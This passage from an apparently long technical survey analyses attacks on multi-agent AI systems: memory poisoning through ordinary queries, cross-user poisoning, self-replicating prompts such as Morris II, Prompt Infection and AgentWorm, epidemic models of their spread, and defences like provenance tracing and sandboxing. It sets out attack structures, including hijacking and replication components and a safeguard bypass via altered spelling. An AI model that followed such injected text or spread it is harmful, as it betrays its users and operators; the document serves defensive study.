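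Even the 63% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, an older attack used for comparison scored 45% for the final effect, although the retrieved entries were all poisoned in only about 1% of tests. With no attack, that agent answered only 51% of questions correctly.

Few attackers can both write to a company's memory and choose words in another person's request. The trigger may be easier to deliver in a network of agents, because many requests come from other agents. If the mail reader copied a phrase from an email into its summary, the orchestrator might search its memory with that phrase. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

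### Poisoning through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that needs neither of those powers. The attacker is a normal user who sends questions and reads the answers. The one large assumption is that the agent keeps a single memory for all its users.

Suppose the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive patient B's data. The attack goes as follows:

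1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under B's number. The agent reasons accordingly, and its memory stores the question together with the reasoning.
2. The attacker asks again with part of the claim removed. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example and reasons the same way.
3. The attacker keeps shortening the claim until the question looks entirely ordinary. The stored reasoning still begins with the false redirection.
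4. Another user asks about patient A. The agent finds several similar questions in its memory and copies the reasoning that went with them.

Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the intended malicious reasoning. Success against victims ranged from 57% for EHRAgent on the MIMIC-III hospital database to 99% for a web-shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Later papers can make the attack sound more effective than it was. *SMSR*, for instance, cites its 98% success rate at injection, which covers only the step of writing to memory.

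These memories also started nearly empty, with four records for EHRAgent and none for the other agents. The researchers then mixed 10 or 15 attack questions, each in several shortened versions, with 30 or 50 questions from ordinary users. When they raised the number of ordinary questions on MIMIC-III from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in this dataset are short and similar from one patient to the next, so legitimate records can take the place of malicious ones in the agent's context. On the other hospital database, eICU, and in the shopping tests, the success rate stayed above 80%. A large memory may therefore offer some protection, but only if it holds enough legitimate records similar to the victim's question, and 100 ordinary questions are too few to tell how well the attack would work on a large company's memory store.

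Detection worked well only when the detector's prompt described the attack. With a prompt written for this specific trick, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attack questions aimed at EHRAgent but none of the 225 aimed at the shopping and question-answering agents. A general prompt caught some attacks on every agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop the attack in the form Dong and colleagues tested. They reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking questions. With separate memories, though, the agent learns less from its work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes a similar trade-off for single agents, where saving and retrieving more helps with long tasks but gives an attacker more openings.

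### One agent writes and another reads

Suppose the mail reader and the records agent never exchange messages but share a project memory. The mail reader saves the claim that the supplier is entitled to the customer list, and the records agent finds it weeks later while preparing a routine export. The orchestrator never gets a chance to refuse the original demand.

AutoGen's shared history is a simple version of such a store, and it seems to have helped injected instructions spread in Triedman and colleagues' tests. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a poisoned contribution early in an AutoGen group chat stays visible to every participant for the rest of the conversation.

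*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, attributes the danger to each agent's trust in the shared store. Corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them. The survey proposes that writing an entry to a shared store may keep or narrow its scope, meaning the users and tasks it applies to, but must never silently widen it. Under this rule, something the mail reader learned from one email couldn't become company policy just because the mail reader saved it to the shared store.

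Guarding the official memory tool isn't enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put harmful goals in agents' instructions. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

Poisoned instructions can also spread between assistants with private memories if their owners exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have a personal assistant with its own memory and no way to contact the others. An assistant reads a poisoned report, remembers the instruction and puts it into the next document it writes, which a colleague's assistant then reads. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to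 eight hops. These results depended on a service run by the attacker. The assistants had learned to send it each new document, and it inserted a fresh copy of the attack. When assistants had to reproduce the attack from memory alone, it degraded with every hop as they summarised and paraphrased it. Companies that block connections to unknown services would therefore prevent the stronger form of the attack.

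### Rules that one user sets for everyone

An agent in a team's chat channel has to take instructions from several people. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one of those people is malicious. In its example, a user asks the agent to include a certain link in all reminders. The agent agrees, and the request stays in the shared conversation history. When a colleague later asks for a reminder, the agent includes the attacker's link.

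The researchers call this cross-user poisoning. Defences that separate instructions from data are poorly suited to stopping it, because the attacker's message is an instruction from a legitimate user. The agent went wrong by applying that instruction to someone else's work. Language models learn to distinguish system, user and assistant roles, but the "user" role covers everyone on the channel. The "user" label in A2A is just as broad, so agents that communicate over A2A could have the same weakness.

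Patlan and colleagues tested the attack on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, by adding them to a Discord server where the researchers controlled every account. Continua had safeguards against this kind of transfer, but the researchers bypassed them by getting it to write in altered spelling, and it then put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another user's account. The paper describes this as actual currency, although the transaction in its reference list was on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. No outside user lost anything in either demonstration.

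For larger tests, the researchers adapted existing benchmark tasks for an airline, an office workspace and a Slack channel, with a language model playing the users. The attack success rates below are averages over the three settings.

| Model | No filter | With an input filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 56% |

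Standard prompt injections succeeded in less than 4% of tests on the same models in the Slack and workspace settings. Patlan and colleagues conclude that cross-user poisoning is a different kind of threat from standard injection. The comparison is a little unfair, because they used published injection wordings from 2024 that model developers have had time to train against. Still, it shows that progress against injected documents did not extend to attacks by malicious colleagues.

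When five tasks ran in the same session and the attack worked at all, it usually affected at least four of them. One defense used a small model to sort users by task and showed the agent only the relevant group's history. Attack success fell to zero, but the test placed the attacker outside the victims' groups, and the defense would not stop a malicious member of the same group. Sorting mistakes also cut some users off from context they needed, which lowered the share of tasks GPT-4.1 completed in the Slack setting from 81% to 67%.

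### Contamination without an attacker

The same thing can happen when everybody is honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied cases in which an agent stores something that is right for one user and applies it to another. They sort these into three types:

- The agent inherits a meaning. One user asks for the most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures counted as lab tests. A later user who asks the same question without that request gets a different top five from the correct one.
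- The agent inherits a way of processing results, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number.
- The agent inherits a procedure. One user agrees that messages with links should be left out of an activity count, and the agent then leaves them out when someone else wants all messages counted.

This case is hard for any defence that relies on spotting malicious text, because it contains none. The original request was reasonable, and the agent was right to follow it.

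Yang and colleagues tested EHRAgent with a shared memory on two hospital databases, and a Slack agent with a shared history. In 57 to 71% of runs, an earlier user's convention changed a later user's result. These figures don't measure how often this happens in real offices, because the researchers wrote the 34 conventions by hand, chose them to cause an error if reused, and paired them with related tasks that the agent completed correctly without them. All runs used GPT-4o. The experiment does show that the agent often reuses an old convention when it no longer applies. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, which the user would have had little reason to question.

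The researchers then had a language model clean each interaction before it entered the shared memory. The model removed personal preferences and local rules, and stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful part.

| Shared memory | Contamination without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversation | 57% | 6% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

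EHRAgent stores the code it wrote as well as the conversation. The cleaner removed the sentence that asked for rounding, but the rounding function remained in the code, and the agent later copied it. A cleaner could perhaps find and remove a single function or condition, but a whole procedure is harder to remove because it affects which tables the code joins and in what order, so no one line contains it.

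Labelling each stored preference with its user's name doesn't always stop an agent from applying it to someone else. In the tests for *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents had these labels and were instructed to prioritise the current user's own preferences. They still sometimes acted on another person's, such as a preference for business-class flights. A program that withholds other users' preferences altogether doesn't rely on the model's judgement in this way, but it also withholds those that would have helped.

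### Finding everything that came from the poisoned entry

Deleting a poisoned entry may not remove its effects, because agents have already read it and written new content based on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of how memory systems handle withdrawn records, cites earlier work that found leftover content after incomplete deletion and called verified forgetting an open problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating the suspect entry and recording what came from it before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace its effects.

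*MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that does this tracing automatically. It records which entries each new entry came from, so the entries form a graph. When someone withdraws an entry, the system follows the links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs, isolates derived summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from sound sources, reverses tool actions where possible, and logs those it can't reverse.

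Suppose the supplier's email arrives in January, the orchestrator saves its note the same day, and the company discovers the fraud in April. By then, several other records are based on that note.

| What the company finds in April | How it arose | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's note that the supplier always gets the customer list | From the mail reader's summary of the email | Revoke it |
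| A digest of supplier terms | The orchestrator summarised the note with eleven genuine ones in February | Isolate it and rebuild it from the eleven |
| A saved database query | The records agent kept the code from the first export | Isolate it and check later exports |
| An address among the approved recipients | The outbox agent added it after the first delivery | Revoke it |
| A supplier profile held by the travel agent | The orchestrator sent it over A2A to arrange a visit | Ask the other company to delete it |
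| Two copies of the customer list in the attacker's hands | The outbox agent sent them in January and March | None, so the company has to deal with the leak |

A search for "customer list" would find the note and perhaps the digest. It would probably miss the approved address and the database query, which contain none of the email's wording. Purging by source works better, provided each entry records the email it came from as well as the agent that wrote it. The orchestrator wrote the note, and the company trusts the orchestrator, so the purge would miss the note if the entry named only its writer.

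*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, includes a small test of such methods. Its developers put 30 poisoned entries of five kinds into a store and scored seven recovery procedures by

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR,

where ER measures how much of the poison is gone, UR how much useful memory remains, and RR how well the store resists the poison's return. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low, so doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Purging by untrusted source, using the format's own source field, did best with 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds. No automatic procedure that spared the rest of the memory could remove instructions embedded in genuine entries from trusted sources, like the supplier's entitlement in the February digest, because deleting them also destroyed the genuine information. The developers' tool sets such entries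 aside for a person to review.

Tracing also fails when a link was never recorded, because *MemTX* can't repair a derivation that is missing from its graph. If the orchestrator wrote the digest without listing its sources, the digest would look independent. The company could instead treat as suspect every entry written in a session that had read a suspect entry, and repeat until it finds no more. This rule is cruder, but it needs only a log of what each session read and wrote. If the orchestrator has loaded the digest at the start of every session since February, though, everything it has written since then is suspect, and restoring a copy of its memory from before the email may be easier than sorting through it all.

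The company also has to delete the email itself. Otherwise the mail reader may summarise it again, and the orchestrator may write the same note. After the repairs, the company can send a routine request about the supplier through an isolated copy of the network and check whether any agent still tries to attach the list.

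## Self-replicating prompts and the conditions for spread

The supplier's demand made two hops and then stopped, because the records agent had no reason to repeat it to anyone else. An attacker who wants to reach every agent in a large network can't rely on each one having such a reason. The attacker can instead include an instruction telling each agent that reads the text to pass all of it on.

A self-replicating prompt is injected text that makes the agent reading it pass a working copy to other agents. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, requires only that the model repeat the prompt in its output, which is enough for one hop. To keep spreading, the copy must include the copying instruction, and the next agent must follow it too. This makes replication harder than a simple relay. If the mail reader's summary keeps the demand for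 the customer list but omits the request to repeat it, the transitive injection can still succeed, but the prompt stops replicating.

A self-replicating prompt spreads only as text, and each victim's own model follows its instructions and passes it on. By contrast, the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a program that uses a locally hosted language model to work out how to break into each new computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), an AI system has to copy itself onto another machine and run there.

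### The comparison with a quine

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file or taking any other input. At first this looks impossible, because a program that contained its own full text in quotation marks would need to contain those quotation marks and their contents as well, and so on without end. The solution, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is to build the program from a data segment, which holds a template of the program, and an instruction segment, which fills the template with the data and prints the result. The same trick works in English:

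Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. The quoted part is the data, and the part before it is the instruction.

Like a quine, a self-replicating prompt produces output containing text that works as the next input. It doesn't need the quine's trick, because the model has the whole prompt in its context and can copy it from there, which would count as cheating in a quine. The prompt can therefore be quite crude. But the model may shorten the text, reword it or refuse to copy it, so the prompt reproduces itself only with some probability, whereas a correct quine does so every time. Programmers can also add unrelated material to a quine, which reproduces it along with the rest. In an attack, the payload is this added material.

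### Morris II and email assistants

Greshake and colleagues sketched a self-replicating prompt in 2023 with a mock-up of an email assistant. The assistant read a prepared email containing instructions, asked for the user's contacts and wrote each of them an email with the same instructions. This was only a sketch because the researchers played the part of the email system and gave the model the prepared email as a system prompt, which carries more authority than an ordinary message.

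In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) followed such copies over many hops. They called their attack Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The attack targets assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to search a user's stored emails and copy the best matches into the context. The assistant stores the attacker's email on arrival. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the search finds the email, and the model copies the email's instructions and private details from other messages into the draft. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

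The researchers define the prompt by what a model G does with it:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

The sign ‖ means that pieces of text are joined together. The jailbreak j is wording meant to make the model obey what follows, r is the instruction to replicate, and m is the instruction to do the harmful work. The result of that work is p₂, and the remaining parts are harmless text that can change from one email to the next. Because j, r and m appear unchanged in the output, it can infect another assistant.

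In the January 2025 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, using an assistant they built and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 stored emails in the context, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both the copied prompt and private data. In a separate test that assumed the search had found the prompt, more than 90% of attempts succeeded up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the success rate had fallen to between 40 and 80%, depending on how many emails the context held. The researchers accepted only exact copies, so a reworded copy that still worked counted as a failure.

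The attack is described as a "zero-click" worm because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the email. The user also has to send a draft that contains the attacker's instructions and a list of private information. The attacker doesn't receive that information, because the prompt can't choose the email's recipients. The 2026 analysis concludes that the work shows the attack is feasible but doesn't demonstrate an uncontrolled worm on public email systems.

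### Prompt Infection in a line of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied self-replication to agents that send messages directly to each other. Their infected prompt has four components:

- Hijacking tells the agent to disregard its original instructions.
- The payload says what to do, and it can give different jobs to agents with different tools.
- Shared data is a space in the prompt where agents record what they find, so that one agent can read a secret and a later one can send it out.
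- Replication tells the agent to pass the whole prompt on.

Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a line, with GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo in every role. Each agent saw the history of all messages under global messaging but far less under local messaging, where the infected prompt had to pass from one agent to the next. They combined each of 120 user instructions, involving emails, PDFs and web pages, with a scam, an attempt to manipulate content and a malware attack, which gave 360 pairs. An attack succeeded if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the infected prompt.

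In a separate test, data theft required at least three compromised agents: one to read the attacker's document, one to read a file of invented personal data and one to write code to send the data out.

Lee and Tiwari compared the self-replicating prompt with one that told the first agent to give the second a certain command but didn't ask for further copies. With global messaging, the self-replicating prompt did better in most tests of scams, manipulated content and malware. Its success rate was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figure must be relative, meaning roughly three times the success rate, and the GPT-4o figure probably is too. For data theft, replication helped with three agents, but with more agents the simpler prompt did better by 8.48% on average. The researchers suggest that copying the prompt gave each agent an extra job, which made a complicated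 theft more likely to fail.

With local messaging, the self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often than with global messaging, because a single agent that failed to pass it on broke the chain. The simpler prompt rarely got beyond the second agent. Lee and Tiwari conclude that self-replication is the "only scalable method" for compromising more than two agents in this arrangement. That conclusion is too strong, because they had written the simpler prompt to travel only one hop. Triedman and colleagues' fake error message traveled two hops without a copying instruction, because each step looked like part of the user's task.

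### Which failures count as resistance

Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-3.5 resisted infection better than GPT-4o overall. They also report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o recognises attacks better. These figures are almost certainly shares of failed attacks, not of all attacks, as the paper states, because they come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. The tests of defences support this reading if they also used GPT-4o, because several defences let nearly all attacks through, which couldn't have happened if the model had ignored two-thirds of them.

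If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 attacks failed on GPT-4o and 70 of 100 failed on GPT-3.5, each model would have ignored between six and seven attacks, and there would be no difference in recognition. The breakdown does show that when an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored it, whereas GPT-3.5 had more often failed to carry it out correctly, for instance by copying the prompt incompletely, mixing it up with the user's request or doing nothing.

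This supports the researchers' warning that a more capable model can be more useful to an attacker once it follows the injected text. Triedman and colleagues suspected that the same is true of orchestrators. But both models that Lee and Tiwari tested are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would follow such a prompt.

### A simulated town

An infection can spread in only one direction along a line of agents. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and talked. Each pair had four exchanges per turn. The researchers infected one agent by replacing its system instructions, so the experiment measured how the infection spread, not how easily an outsider could introduce it.

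The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10, and after 6.3 in a town of 20. For 50 agents, the paper's percentages imply about 10.7 turns. The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially at first and then levelled off. Random meetings tend to produce this pattern, called logistic growth, because a new infection requires an infected agent to meet an uninfected one, and uninfected agents become scarcer as the infection spreads.

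Lee and Tiwari found that the infection took little more than twice as long to spread through a town five times the size. They conclude that it spreads more efficiently in larger populations, but early exponential growth would produce the same pattern even if each agent were equally infectious in every town. When the number of infected agents doubles every turn or so, a much larger town needs only a few more turns.

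The infection's spread depended on whether agents retrieved the infected prompt from memory. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved the three memories with the highest combined scores for relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. It gave the infected prompt an average of 1.94 with GPT-4o and 1.00 with GPT-3.5, so agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection died out after about three turns. Adding a sentence that asked the rating model for the highest score raised the averages to 10.00 and 9.84, and the infection spread throughout the town. Retrieval also reset a memory's recency score, so each use of the prompt made the next one more likely.

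### LLM tagging

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM tagging, in which the program puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the receiving model can tell the text did not come from the user. They tested it alone and combined with existing defences. Among these, marking uses a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's. An instruction defence tells the model never to modify the user's instructions, and a sandwich repeats those instructions around the other agent's message.

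| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Tagging alone | 5% lower than with no defence |
| Marking alone | 76% |
| Sandwich and tagging | 16% |
| Instruction defence and tagging | 3% |
| Marking and tagging | 0% |

Tagging corrects mistakes about who sent a message. Since it helped so little alone, such mistakes probably weren't the main reason the agents obeyed. The tag also identifies only the last sender. In the supplier case, it would have correctly identified the orchestrator as the sender of the request to the records agent.

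The combinations look much better, but their 0% attack success rate may not last. Marking alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers disguised the symbol, after which 76% got through. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated prompts might also get past tagging.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the difference between an infection that takes over the town and one that dies after three turns with the reproduction number, R. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition, the average number of new cases that one infectious individual causes when everybody else is still susceptible. For agents, the simplest version is

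R = k × p,

where k is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts while it is infected, and p is the probability that a contact turns the other agent into a new source of infection. With five contacts and a probability of 0.3, R is 1.5. One infected agent leads on average to 1.5 new ones, those lead to 2.25, and after ten hops a single generation contains about 58. An infection can keep growing only if R is above 1.

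R is an average, so an infection with R = 1.5 can still die out. If the five contacts are independent, the first agent infects nobody with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Including chains that end later, the total chance that the infection dies out is about 32%. When R is below 1, an infection can still spread to several agents before it ends. The expected total is 1 / (1 − R), so with R = 0.8 one infection leads to an average of five infected agents, counting the first, which could be every agent in a small company.

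Agents may infect each other through several channels, and the channels' contributions to R add up as long as they reach different agents. Suppose an infected agent sends messages to three others, each with a 0.2 chance of infection, and two more read its notes in a shared store, each with a 0.25 chance. Messages then cause 0.6 new infections on average, and notes cause 0.5. Testing either channel alone would suggest that the infection can't sustain itself, because each gives an R below 1, but together they give R = 1.1.

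### What copying errors do

The calculation so far assumes that every copy is as infectious as the first. If copying errors reduce transmissibility by 10% at each hop, R falls in every generation, and the infection in the worked example can grow for only four hops.

| Generation | New infections without errors | R with 10% loss per hop | New infections with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
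| 2 | 2.3 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.98 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

On average, this infection reaches about 19 further agents and then dies out, however large the network is.

The result depends on the errors accumulating. Suppose instead that each copy has a 10% chance of being useless and otherwise works as well as the original. R is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 in every generation, and the infection keeps growing. An experiment that measures only the first hop can't distinguish these cases. *Mind Viruses* (2026), on self-propagating ideas, therefore measures the probability of infection separately at each hop. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models how coding agents copy malicious skills from a shared library, assumes that an agent's own copies spread about as well as the attacker's original, but acknowledges that the two rates may differ.

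Cohen and colleagues' test over 20 hops gives some idea of the loss. A success rate of 90% at the 11th hop corresponds to losing about 1% of intact copies per hop. A fall from there to 40% by the 20th, the worst result for any context size, would mean losing about 9% per hop. At the 20th hop, the prompt still succeeded almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 10% loss is therefore fairly high for a prompt that models copy word for word, but it might be too low for one that they summarise, as the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did, unless the attacker keeps supplying fresh copies.

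### Recovery and cleaning

An infected agent stops spreading the prompt when something removes it from the agent's context and memory, or when the agent no longer retrieves it. Recovery lowers R by reducing the number of contacts an agent makes while infected. With p = 0.3, R falls below 1 if agents make fewer than 3.3 contacts on average before recovering. Agents that contact five others a minute would have to recover within 40 seconds on average, so a nightly memory scan would be far too late.

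*Cowpox* (2025), a defence for agents that exchange images, uses an equation for agents that chat in pairs:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

Here r is the infected share of the agents, β is the probability that an infected agent infects the agent responding to it, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infection passes only to the responder, so an infected agent can spread it in about half of its chats, which is where the 2 comes from. The infection persists if β is greater than 2γ. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) arrives at the same threshold.

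An agent that recovers with probability γ in each round stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, which makes R = β / 2γ. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, R is again 1.5. The infection doesn't reach every agent this time, because some agents recover while others catch it. The infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or one third. Raising γ to 0.15 would eventually end the outbreak.

In this model, a recovered agent can be reinfected immediately, as would happen if a company deleted poisoned memories but changed nothing else. If cleaning also makes the agent resistant, for example by adding a filter that recognises the prompt, the infection gradually runs out of agents to infect. Cowpox is designed to spread such resistance. When one of its special agents finds a suspicious image, it creates a harmless version, the cure, that other agents will retrieve instead of the infected one. The cure lowers β and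 spreads through the same chats as the infection.

The number of infected agents may fall because operators are isolating or resetting them, so a decline doesn't show that the models are correcting themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore counts isolation and resetting as recovery in its epidemic model but doesn't treat either as evidence of self-correction.

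### Assumptions that fail in real networks

The formula k × p treats all agents as alike, and *AgentWorm* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of spread. In real networks, an orchestrator usually has many more contacts than a subagent. If each orchestrator in a large network works with 20 subagents and each subagent works for two orchestrators, there are ten subagents for every orchestrator. The average agent therefore has 40/11, or about 3.6, contacts. With p = 0.25, the formula gives R = 0.91, so the infection should die out.

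But an orchestrator that catches the infection from one of its subagents infects 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 other subagents on average, and each of those infects its other orchestrator with probability 0.25. Each infected orchestrator therefore leads to about 1.19 new ones two hops later, so the infection grows. The average was misleading because the agents with the most contacts are also the most likely to catch the infection. Making the orchestrators resistant would stop the spread without any change to the subagents, so they are the best place for a defence.

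Most people also email the same colleagues repeatedly, so a worm's later emails would increasingly go to assistants that already had it. This may partly explain why research on Morris II describes its growth in conflicting ways. Cohen (2025), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, the peer-reviewed version, claims that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days, and calls this super-linear growth. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls the spread sublinear. At the earlier version's rate of one successful draft in five, infecting 20 new clients would require emailing about 100 different people, all with suitable assistants that the worm hadn't yet reached.

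The probabilities may not be independent either, especially if all the agents run on the same model. Suppose a prompt infects 30% of agents across many companies because it nearly always works on some models and never works on others. In a network that uses only one model, R is then either about 5 or 0, not the average of 1.5. An operator could quickly learn which by testing the prompt on one of the network's agents, but a test on a different model would reveal very little.

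Finally, p can change during an outbreak. A company may require approval before agents send certain messages, or its model provider may add a filter that blocks the prompt for every customer at once. The attacker may then reword the prompt. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, because a single-step benchmark can't measure it.

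## Self-replicating prompts in agent and office software

Researchers built both the email assistant that carried Morris II and the simulated town where Prompt Infection spread. Neither experiment shows whether a self-replicating prompt would survive in software that people use for real work. Filters and access settings in that software may hinder the prompt, but the software also has features that the experiments lacked, including configuration files that load at every start, add-ons from public marketplaces, timers that start agents with nobody present, and documents that colleagues send each other.

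### The files OpenClaw loads at every start

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal AI agent on one's own computer. It connects to more than 50 messaging platforms, and the agent can run shell commands, control a browser and manage files. The project counted over 40,000 active instances in April 2026, according to *AgentWorm*, which tested a self-replicating prompt on it. Each instance has a workspace of plain text files:

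- SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values and limits.
- AGENTS.md is its operating manual, including the steps it takes at the start of each session.
- Memory files, such as MEMORY.md, hold what the agent noted in earlier sessions.
- Skills are packages of instructions, often from third parties. Anyone can publish one on the marketplace ClawHub, which scans for malware but doesn't require a code review.

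OpenClaw copies these files into the system prompt without checking who last changed them, and the agent can edit them by default. If the agent copies a stranger's request from a group chat into AGENTS.md, it treats the request as one of the owner's rules in the next session.

### AgentWorm's cycle

The worm exploits this in three stages:

1. Persistence: an infected agent persuades another agent to add text to its AGENTS.md. Part of the text goes among the start-up steps, and part becomes a standing rule about what to post in shared channels.
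2. Execution: OpenClaw loads the file at the next start, and the agent carries out the payload.
3. Propagation: when the agent next replies in a shared channel, the standing rule makes it pass the worm on to the other agents there.

An infected agent can pass the worm to a new agent by posting a link to a web page that contains the worm's text, recommending a malicious skill whose set-up procedure adds the text, or sending the text directly. The payloads gathered information about the host computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further instructions from the attacker's web address.

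The researchers ran several copies of unmodified OpenClaw on one machine in an isolated network, with a relay program in place of the messaging platforms. They infected the first agent by script, prepared the web pages and skill packages, and then let the agents interact on their own. An infected agent had three attempts at each target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The researchers ran 50 trials of every combination of route, payload and model, for a total of 2,250. They counted a trial as a success only if the target completed all three stages.

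| Model | Web page | Third-party skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The abstract describes an infection cycle set off by a single message, but the 63% success rate includes repeated attempts. On average, about 46% of first attempts succeeded. Retrying helped most against DeepSeek-V3.2, raising the success rate from 54% to 78%. The tests included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

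Skills may work so well because setting one up normally involves following the instructions that come with it. But the researchers installed the packages in advance, so the 82% doesn't account for the chance that ClawHub's scan catches the skill or that an agent declines to install it.

In *AgentWorm*'s tests, the worm's success rate varied with its payload, although the paper concludes that it didn't. When the worm reached GLM-5 by direct message, it succeeded in 62% of trials with the information-gathering payload but only 16% with the payload that fetched further instructions.

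### How far the worm travelled

In 90 further tests, the researchers followed the worm from agent to agent for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages. Both routes deliver the text from a fixed file, so the text stays the same at each hop. Chains through direct messages averaged 3.0 hops because each model reworded the text. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions for changing the configuration file grew vaguer. This happened even though the infected agent asked its target to paste back the new configuration and compared it with the original word by word.

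On average, a further hop succeeded 96% of the time through skills and 74% by direct message. If those rates held, five further hops in a row would succeed about 82% of the time through skills and 22% by direct message. The 22% figure may be too high if errors from rewording accumulate. These tests apparently ran on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect.

The researchers project that infections would level off at 95% or more of 40,000 OpenClaw instances if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle. This assumes that every infected agent tries to infect five others per cycle and keeps trying each one for as long as the trials allowed. They expect slower spread in practice, because real channels are full of other messages and people may notice an agent asking others to change their configuration.

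### Carriers that never run the payload

The researchers use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that refuse the harmful part of the worm but still spread it. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the worm's text into its configuration in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but executed the payload in only 48%.

One of OpenClaw's own security settings produces many more infections in which no payload runs. When the researchers limited the agents to a short list of harmless shell commands, no payload ran, but the agents still wrote the worm into AGENTS.md in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool. An operator who looked only for malicious commands would miss these infections.

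Written rules reduced the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models tested. The researchers took these rules from guides and templates that OpenClaw users share. The strictest set prohibited the agent from changing its own files on instructions from a message, web page or skill. The rules and the worm's text were in the same file, and the model often followed the worm's text because its steps were more specific.

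Only sandboxing stopped the infection completely. When it is on, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any change to AGENTS.md when the session ends. It would presumably also discard changes that the owner had asked the agent to make. The result applies only to attacks that need the file, so it doesn't cover an instruction that agents relay within one session.

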